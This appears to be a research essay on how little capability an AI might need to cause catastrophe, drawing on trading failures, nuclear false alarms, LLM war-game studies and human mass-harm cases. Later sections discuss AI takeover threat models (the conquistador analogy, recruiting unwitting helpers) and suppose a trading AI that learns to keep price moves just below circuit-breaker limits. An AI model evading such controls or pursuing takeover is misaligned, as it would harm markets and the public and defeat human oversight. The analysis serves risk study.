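When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that it had finished. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After roughly 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

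Knight had chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could block an order. While the router was still trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

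That mistaken repair closely resembles what Perrow described. But the SEC thought that simply double-checking the installation could have averted the event, and high-reliability researchers recommend that habit. The rule requiring adequate controls did not prevent the event, though it had already been in force for a year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

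### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update

Knight's error stayed on its own servers, though its trades moved market prices. A program that copies itself can spread to other organizations' computers. In June 2017 attackers hid a malicious program, later named NotPetya, in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The program was disguised as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims had no practical way to recover their data. It spread automatically inside company networks and reached other countries within hours through the offices of multinational firms. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

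Releasing NotPetya was misuse, since its makers wanted to do damage. It is relevant to misalignment because it also hit companies far outside Ukraine, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The makers may have accepted some spillover, but it is hard to see why they would have wanted to hit Rosneft, and they had no apparent way to call the program back. NotPetya had no goals or understanding, though its makers needed considerable skill to write it. A weak AI system could do similar damage if someone gave it such a program, but a system that had to write one would need to be much more capable.

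The security company CrowdStrike caused comparable disruption by accident. Its software runs deep inside Windows computers to detect attacks, and it receives frequent automatic updates. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that relied on 21 inputs. The software on customers' machines supplied only 20, and the machines crashed when they tried to read the missing one. An automated check failed to catch the mismatch because it also had a bug.

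CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, which Microsoft put at less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many could not start properly to download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

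Perrow had warned that safety devices can cause accidents by adding complexity, and here the device was a product that companies had bought for protection. The systems were also more tightly coupled than many customers realised. Organisations with no business ties to one another failed within the same hour because they all automatically accepted updates from one supplier.

### How low a floor the cases support

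None of the programs had more than a trace of intelligence. A program therefore needs almost no capability to cause a loss of several billion dollars if it has enough access and the defences around it are poor. CrowdStrike's software had deep access to millions of machines, and Knight's router could commit the firm to billions of dollars of trades without anyone's approval.

The cases are less direct evidence about *misaligned* systems, since CrowdStrike's update was a malfunction and NotPetya was a weapon. The mutual fund's program comes closest, because it correctly followed a target that left out price, which its owner presumably cared about. A cleverer program might have been safer. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours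 to sell. The comparison is imperfect because the market on 6 May was already under stress, but a program that slowed down as prices fell would probably have done less harm.

The damage was also far below the stricter definitions of catastrophe. Ten billion dollars exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws, though those laws count property damage, which may not include lost business. But it is at most a tenth of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition. None of the four incidents killed nearly as many people as the Bhopal disaster.

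One reason is that the programs mostly acted on records rather than directly on bodies or machinery. Exchanges could agree to cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash, but the harm from a gas leak can't be reversed that way. Other traders gained some of the money that Knight lost. The computers that NotPetya wiped were usable again once technicians had reinstalled their software, although rebuilding was slow and expensive. These cases don't settle whether people can usually repair the damage that weak systems do. A fault in a network that warns of nuclear attack could have far worse consequences than one in a stock exchange.

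A financial shock could still kill people indirectly if it stopped wages, credit or food supplies for long enough. The Flash Crash lasted 36 minutes, and Kirilenko and colleagues thought such events probably do little to impair the market's basic function of allocating money and risk. A market failure would have to last much longer and spread well beyond the exchanges to cause mass deaths.

### AI agents in trading

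Central banks have begun to ask whether newer AI systems could cause longer or deeper crises. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that many firms might come to rely on the same few models or data, and so take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. The committee also said that a trading system could learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described a hypothetical future in which AI agents told to maximise profit end up manipulating the market together.

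The system described in the warning about stress would be misaligned in the full sense, because it would have learned a goal that its owner never chose. It would also need more ability than any program in the Flash Crash had, since it would have to discover how its own trades affect other traders and exploit what it found. It would still be a narrow optimizer, because it would need to do this in only one domain.

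Experimental evidence is limited and somewhat reassuring. In a Federal Reserve working paper of October 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments, using language models in place of human traders. The models relied more on their own information and copied other traders less than people had, which might mean fewer bubbles. But they did copy other traders when instructed to pursue profit, the instruction a real trading firm would be most likely to give.

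These systems also seem to have had little independence so far. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2 per cent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. That could change quickly. In January 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament urged the two regulators to run stress tests specifically for AI-driven market shocks.

Circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading after a sharp price movement, are the obvious defence, and the record from 2010 is encouraging. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credited the five-second pause with letting traders supply the orders that led to the recovery. In separate testimony, CME Group said the E-Mini stopped falling at that moment, while shares, which had no equivalent mechanism, kept falling steeply. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but Kirilenko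 and colleagues also recommended wider use of short pauses. US regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual shares.

Later trading halts have had mixed results. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors appear to have rushed to sell before the limits took effect, and the authorities suspended the rule within a week. When the pound plunged in October 2016, a pause in currency futures may have made the fall worse, because dealers in the much larger main currency market used futures prices as a guide.

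A trading pause helps most when prices have fallen for no good reason and willing buyers need time to respond. It would probably have limited the damage from the kinds of programs that traded in 2010. It helps much less when many firms have built up similar positions over months, because they will still want to sell when trading resumes. An AI system that profits from market stress might also learn which price movements trigger a pause and keep each movement just below the limit.

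## False alarms and automation in nuclear command

Nuclear warning networks are even more tightly coupled than the markets of 2010, because nobody can pause a missile in flight the way an exchange can stop trading for five seconds when prices collapse. A mistaken launch could also kill far more people than any accident described so far, whether or not it could end humanity.

### From a sensor to a launch order

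*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the American system worked when the two senators investigated it. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. The data went to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. These three posts also received some satellite and radar data directly, so they could compare it with NORAD's analysis.

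If something looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people and started protective steps, such as getting command aircraft off the ground. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. They held four threat assessment conferences and had never held a missile attack conference.

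A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a submarine close to the coast can strike much sooner. Detection and assessment take up part of that time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an estimate that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. After a warning system wrongly reported a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon, Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, said the false alarm had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

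The time is so short because of launch on warning, the policy of firing one's own missiles before the enemy's arrive. It is meant to avoid losing missiles in silos, which might not survive an attack. A government willing to rely on submarines to retaliate could wait to see whether any warheads exploded. As of 2019, the United States and Russia each kept hundreds of warheads ready to fire within minutes of an order, and the leaders of both countries could retaliate before confirming an attack, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

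### The test data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed about 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The data came from a software test that simulated a world war. The U.S. Space Force says the test was supposed to run on an off-line backup system, but the simulated attack somehow reached the live displays.

Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, gave Carter the official account twelve days after the incident. In the main memo, defence secretary Harold Brown said that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and that a senior officer at the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers there and at SAC saw that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing. The conference judged the warning false less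 than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD's own assessment came after eight minutes.

In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert. Brown had better access to the records, though he had a reason to be reassuring.

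He told Carter that a repeat was now impossible because nobody could connect the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. But test data entered the warning system as real twice in March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a radar's computer processed a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and set a switch to the wrong position. Officers recognised both errors immediately and had been given 72 hours' notice of the second test. NORAD eventually moved such testing to a separate $16 million facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

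### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next serious alarm came from a chip worth about 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a researcher on nuclear forces, used declassified documents to reconstruct what happened on 3 June. The times are approximate and in Washington local time.

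| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC apparently orders the engines off but keeps the crews on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
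| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

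Senators Hart and Goldwater report that officers had good reasons to doubt the screens. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. All the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, yet the alarm lasted 33 minutes. The senators say that the duty officer called the second conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation far too generous, since the officers could have ended the incident much earlier.

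On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and the fault recurred. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, even though everyone now knew that the system could produce false numbers. The conference ended after four minutes, but SAC kept its own alert going for another 13 minutes.

GAO blamed the false warnings on insufficient software checks of outgoing messages. Before June, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts. It then added a display to show these messages and changed the format of the line checks. GAO also wrote that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", though its review was mainly about computers and how NORAD bought them.

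One of these alarms may have come close to reaching Carter. In a second-hand account by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to say that about 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, when there was certainly an alarm shortly before 3 a.m. If the account is accurate, the warning officers' doubts took several minutes to reach one of the president's closest advisers.

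### The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker outside Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported an American missile, followed by four more. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were tense. Petrov reported a false alarm, although RFE/RL says that his orders were to pass any warning up the chain of command.

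Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the reasons Petrov later offered for judging the alarm false. He thought the United States would begin a war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket exhaust. Decades later, Petrov told the BBC that he was certain the alarm was false only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

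The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that people credit Petrov with preventing a retaliatory attack. That may overstate his role, because he could not launch anything, and the people who could might also have doubted the warning. His reasoning about the number of missiles was sound, but it would not have exposed the false alarm of November 1979, when screens showed the kind of barrage he would have expected from a real attack.

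### A thin margin or a working system

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that such events show how small the margin of safety was. He compared the theories of Perrow and the Berkeley researchers with the history of US nuclear forces and concluded that Perrow's fitted it better. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the same false alerts could have been much more dangerous during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, when officers might have launched bombers or done something worse. Sagan also thought that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that the command system had deeper faults.

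Others argue that layers of human checks worked every time. Brzezinski told Carter that Brown considered the system "vindicated" in 1979, because people had contained and corrected the errors. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Sending crews to their aircraft was a sensible precaution that SAC could reverse, and senior leaders would have had to approve many more steps before an attack. Huessy's opinion column *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses the senators' findings in a continuing policy dispute, against critics who say America's land-based missiles are on a hair trigger and should be retired.

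The defenders are probably right that neither American alarm came within minutes of a launch. Officers quickly found evidence against the warnings, and nobody began to prepare an attack order. But the defenders' argument depends heavily on the independent sensors. Human judgement worked well when people could compare NORAD's screen with a separate source, but the decision to keep SAC's alert going on 6 June suggests that their judgement was less reliable when they had a procedure to follow.

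A false alarm in January 1995 went higher than any of these. Russian radars picked up a research rocket launched off Norway that looked like the start of an American attack, and the lower layers did not stop the alarm before it reached President Boris Yeltsin, who could order a launch. Yeltsin said the alarm led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues.

Sagan's point about timing is especially important because precautions on one side can alarm the other. After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own, setting off a chain reaction. A US defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

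### What a near miss says about probability

It is tempting to treat each harmless alarm as evidence that the next one will be harmless too. Suppose that every alarm has the same independent chance *p* of causing a war, and that *n* alarms have passed without one. The highest value of *p* that the record leaves open, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, this gives an upper limit of about 53 per cent. Four harmless alarms therefore cannot rule out that each one had an even chance of ending in war. Nobody thinks the risk was that high, but only because of what people know about the safeguards. The 147 display conferences lower the limit to about 2 per cent, which would still allow for about two nuclear wars a year at the rate of roughly 100 such conferences annually.

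The assumption that all alarms are equally dangerous is also unrealistic. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a war in calm times and a 1 in 100 chance during a crisis, and that crises take up 2 per cent of the time. About two-thirds of the total risk would then come from crises, although 98 per cent of alarms would happen in calm times. Decades of harmless alarms might therefore be weak evidence of how dangerous an alarm is during a crisis. The record is also biased, because people can only study the alarms that did not end in a full-scale war.

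A near miss is more useful as evidence of how a system fails than of how likely war is. The June 1980 alarms showed that a routine test of a communications line could look like an attack warning, and that NORAD could not see the messages it was sending. Engineers could fix both problems without knowing the probability of war.

### Perimeter and the promises of human control

In the cases so far, people decided how to respond to a machine's false warning. The Soviet Union also built a system, Perimeter, that left much less for people to decide. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them and destroy their communications before they could order retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could launch a semi-automatic strike under conditions such as lost contact with the leadership and nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A few officers in a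 deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

By these accounts, Perimeter was therefore not a fully automatic doomsday machine. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who studied nuclear command, was still uneasy that it gave so much power to a few people and left so much of the process to machines. Perimeter may have been operational into the early 1990s, but Russia has not declassified enough to show how it developed. One argument for the system is that leaders who know retaliation is certain have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This holds only if the system can reliably distinguish a nuclear attack from, for example, an earthquake combined with a communications failure.

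Other states might instead find automation attractive because it could make their nuclear threats more credible. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that automation may have this effect because it reduces human control.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define control or provide for inspections, and Biden left office two months later. Either government could abandon the statement without breaking a treaty.

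The wording of the 2024 statement would still allow a person to make the final decision entirely on the basis of an AI system's analysis. Podvig argues that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little, because the operators of June 1980 gave great weight to a screen of random numbers even though other data contradicted it. He asks readers to imagine that the screen had instead shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. The 2022 promise covers the information as well as the decision, but it does not specify how much of the analysis a machine may do.

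### Language models in nuclear war games

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had several language models run simulated nations and found that the models tended to escalate conflicts, occasionally as far as using nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents and disobedience.

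Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, which the accident rule raised to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

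GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Real warnings come with deadlines, so a safety test without one could have given a very misleading impression of the model.

These results are weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. There were few games, and the deadlines came with particular storylines, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. The models were told to play leaders with given personalities, one of them unpredictable, and they may have treated the whole exercise as fiction. There were also no human players for comparison, though Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since tested models on a wider range of nuclear decisions, including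 arms control.

The games also gave the models much more authority than governments are publicly considering. Payne writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring AI as an aid to human judgement. A model that favours escalation would be less dangerous as one of several advisers than as a commander, but it could still do harm if its advice reached a leader with five minutes to decide.

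### Ability or authority

In June 1980, a failed chip produced false readings of a missile attack, and bomber crews were starting their engines two minutes after the first one. The chip had no intelligence, but SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, SAC told the officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions. This made a false alert less likely without making any machine more capable, because NORAD's data alone was usually no longer enough to trigger one.

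How capable an AI must be to start a nuclear war depends mainly on how much authority people give to a machine's output. If a warning could launch missiles automatically, the AI would need almost no capability, since even a broken sensor might be enough. If people had to check the warning against independent evidence, the AI would need to be far more capable to deceive them. It might have to fake matching signals in several separate networks, or persuade experienced officers to ignore the sensors that disagreed.

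But governments could again lower the capability an AI would need to cause a catastrophe without giving any machine the power to launch. They might, for example, use one AI system to combine all the satellite and radar data into a single assessment. A fairly simple specification error could then be dangerous. Hart and Goldwater noted that a warning system must be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators with false detections. If developers penalised a missed attack much more heavily than a false alarm, the system might learn to report an attack whenever the evidence was ambiguous. It could do this without any wider understanding, and officers who saw only its assessment could not check it against separate sensor readings.

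## What people of ordinary ability have done, and whether AI is comparable

In nuclear command, the authority people give to a machine can matter more than its intelligence. Something similar may be true of people, since many of those who have caused mass death were not unusually clever. This suggests an argument about AI:

1. People of ordinary intelligence have caused mass death.
2. Intelligence was not what limited them.
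3. So a misaligned AI system below the level of the best humans could do the same.

The first premise is plainly true, but the second is true only in some cases. Even in those cases, the conclusion doesn't follow without evidence that an AI system could obtain what people relied on instead of intelligence to cause destruction, such as a trusted job or loyal followers.

### A co-pilot with a trusted job

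On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. According to the French accident investigators' final report, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), he was 27 and had 919 hours of flying experience, compared with the captain's 6,763. He had to do little to crash the plane. Half an hour after take-off, the captain left the cockpit. Less than 30 seconds later the co-pilot changed the autopilot's settings to make the plane descend, and the autopilot flew it down over the next ten minutes.

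He had done the hard part long before the flight, by qualifying as a pilot and getting a job at an airline. That job also put him behind a cockpit door that airlines had reinforced to keep hijackers out, and the door kept the captain out too. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly but could not control the plane from the ground.

The airline did not know that the co-pilot was dangerous. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the aviation authorities, and the airline never received some of his sick notes. BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly. Within days of the crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times.

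This case fits the argument best of all the human cases, because almost all the destructive power came from access to the aircraft. An AI system with the same access would need very little skill, since even an ordinary autopilot can make a plane descend. But the access also limited the harm, because crashing one aircraft can kill only the people on board and those it hits. The attacks of 11 September 2001, in which 19 hijackers seized four airliners, killed about 3,000 people, which is mass-casualty harm by any of the legal definitions but very far from a threat to civilisation.

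### A cult with money and scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to do much more damage but did less. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that his followers should hasten the apocalypse. Most of what outsiders know about its weapons programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, whose team interviewed former leaders of the cult. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) summarises the findings on biological weapons. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

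Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, mostly in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attacks injured no one. Several members accidentally exposed themselves to the material and stayed well. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous organism. If it had, it would probably still have failed, because its members had little idea how to grow the material, protect themselves from it or spread it effectively. They lacked tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily get from books. Danzig said that such work takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), and he thought chemical weapons were easier for people with the right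 training. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman's *Existential Terrorism* (2023). The Germanwings co-pilot, acting alone and without a laboratory, killed more than eleven times as many people in ten minutes.

The second premise is therefore false of Aum's biological programme, which was limited by a lack of skill. Skill matters more in a project with many stages than in a single act. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has five stages and a group has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each one. It will complete all five about once in 400 attempts. A group with a 60 per cent chance at each stage will succeed about once in 13. Doubling the chance of success at each stage makes a group 32 times as likely to complete the project, whereas it would only double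 the chance of completing a one-step task.

Bleek attributes Aum's failure as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task. Its members had short attention spans, gave little thought to technical problems, and were fascinated by earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. A more patient group with the same education might have done better. That is a reason not to treat Aum's failure as proof that such weapons are out of reach for any group less capable than a state laboratory. But it doesn't support the claim that weak AI systems could succeed, because working carefully on one problem for several years also takes considerable ability.

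### A leader whose orders other people carried out

Political leaders have killed far more people than any pilot or cult. Pol Pot, who led Cambodia's communist Khmer Rouge, went to Paris as a young man to study radio electronics, failed his exams and lost his scholarship. Between April 1975 and January 1979, his government caused the deaths of an estimated 1.5 to 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people through executions, overwork, hunger and disease. He did not have to kill anyone himself, because soldiers emptied the cities at gunpoint, local officials controlled the food, and guards ran the prisons.

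Pol Pot's failure in an electronics exam is weak evidence about his political ability, and he may have been very good at building a movement. But he clearly did not need exceptional scientific or technical skill. His destructive power came from followers who obeyed him, and it took him more than twenty years, a civil war and foreign support before he could give orders to a whole country.

Followers also restrain a leader, because they can refuse. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this point about governments misusing AI. He argues that autocrats have needed people to carry out their orders, that most people will only go so far, and that obedient machines would remove that limit.

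The difficulty for a misaligned system is getting people to obey it. A system that had to build a movement from nothing would need considerable political skill. One that a government had installed to allocate food or draft orders would need much less, because officials might follow its instructions out of habit. That obedience would come from the access the system had been given, and officials could still refuse if they noticed something was wrong.

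### Small forces that conquered empires

Some leaders have gathered followers much faster than Pol Pot did. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 AI Impacts post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three small European forces that took control of large regions within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

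Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to argue that an AI might not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He was responding to people who thought it would, some of whom argued that China is far more capable than any individual and still cannot conquer the world, so an AI would have to be more capable than China. The conquistadors began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources. Kokotajlo thinks they won because their technology was somewhat better and they had more experience with the strategy and diplomacy of conquest. They were especially good at finding local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors.

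The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that the main cause was disease. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people in both American empires, and it started the civil war that Pizarro found on arrival. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have been vastly stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards. Barnett did not accept that strength falls in proportion to population. He thought a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command and more or less stops being a civilisation.

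Kokotajlo at first cautioned that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this caveat after reading three histories of the conquests. He also argued that closer to half the population had died when the Spanish took over, that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had made his most important alliance, and that Afonso had no help from disease. Barnett replied to the last point that Afonso captured trading ports, not whole civilisations.

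Another reader of the AI Impacts post quoted a military historian who thought the technological gap in the Americas was overwhelming. The historian thought guns mattered less than horses, metal axes and other much older things that the Aztecs and Incas lacked, and also described Portuguese warships as practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If this is right, the conquests are weaker evidence that a small advantage is enough.

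Kokotajlo denied picking a few successes from many failures, but some expeditions did fail disastrously. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four are known to have survived. They had much the same technology as Cortés, but no rich empire to capture and no powerful allies.

The conquests seem to refute the idea that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else combined, but they are less informative about weak AI. Kokotajlo had in mind an AI that surpasses the best people by about as much as they surpass average people. Such a system would be more capable than any human but would fall short of superintelligence. The argument therefore supports the claim that an AI could take over the world without being superintelligent, but not the claim that an AI of ordinary human ability could do so.

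### What an AI system lacks, and what it has instead

An AI system that matched an ordinary adult in every mental skill would still be in a very different position. It has no body, so it can act on the world only through equipment someone has connected or people who do what it asks. Aum's scientists failed partly because they had too little hands-on laboratory experience, and a language model has none. Tools that help design pathogens and chemicals would not give it that experience.

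An AI system also lacks the legal standing that let Aum buy land, factories and a surplus military helicopter, and let the Germanwings co-pilot hold a pilot's licence. To buy or rent something, it needs a person or company to act on its behalf. This is a real obstacle, but a user may already have weakened it by giving the system a payment card or a company account.

An AI's lack of natural allies may be a more serious disadvantage. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because they hated Aztec rule and he seemed able to end it. An AI system has no army to offer, and most people would presumably side with other people against it. The essay *Minimum Viable Exterminator*, which argues that a system well short of general human intelligence might be able to kill everyone, admits that recruiting helpers could be difficult, but points out that the Islamic State persuaded strangers over the internet to travel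 to Syria. Those recruits were joining a movement with human leaders and a cause they already believed in, so the comparison makes recruitment look easier than it would be for an AI. But helpers don't always need to know what they are helping with. Many ordinary members of Aum worked in its weapons facilities, and Bleek thinks they often did so unknowingly.

Developers can also test an AI system in ways nobody could test a pilot. Nobody could have put the Germanwings co-pilot through ten thousand simulated flights, alone in the cockpit and unaware of the simulation, to find out whether he would ever crash the plane, but a developer can do something close to that with software. Such tests can still miss the condition that triggers dangerous behavior, such as the deadline under which GPT-5.2 behaved far more violently in Payne's war games.

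Other differences make AI more dangerous than a person of similar ability. It can act much faster, as Knight Capital's router did when it made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It doesn't get bored or tired, and it has nothing to lose. People usually have strong inhibitions against killing, and Aum's leaders overcame theirs only gradually. They concealed an accidental death in 1988, in 1989 murdered a member who wanted to leave, and only later attacked the public. A simple program that controls a valve has no such inhibitions. Developers do train language models to refuse harmful requests, which may have a similar effect, but Amodei concedes that users can get around this training in every model.

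Copying may be the most important difference, because it makes failures happen together. Suppose 100,000 pilots each have an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of deliberately crashing. In about one year in ten, at least one will, and there will hardly ever be more than one. Now suppose 100,000 copies of one AI model do the same job, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that an update gives the model a flaw with the same effect. The expected number of dangerous operators is 0.1 a year in both cases. With the AI, almost every year is safe, but in about one year in a million all 100,000 copies are dangerous at once. A second pilot is therefore a much better safeguard than a second copy of the same model.

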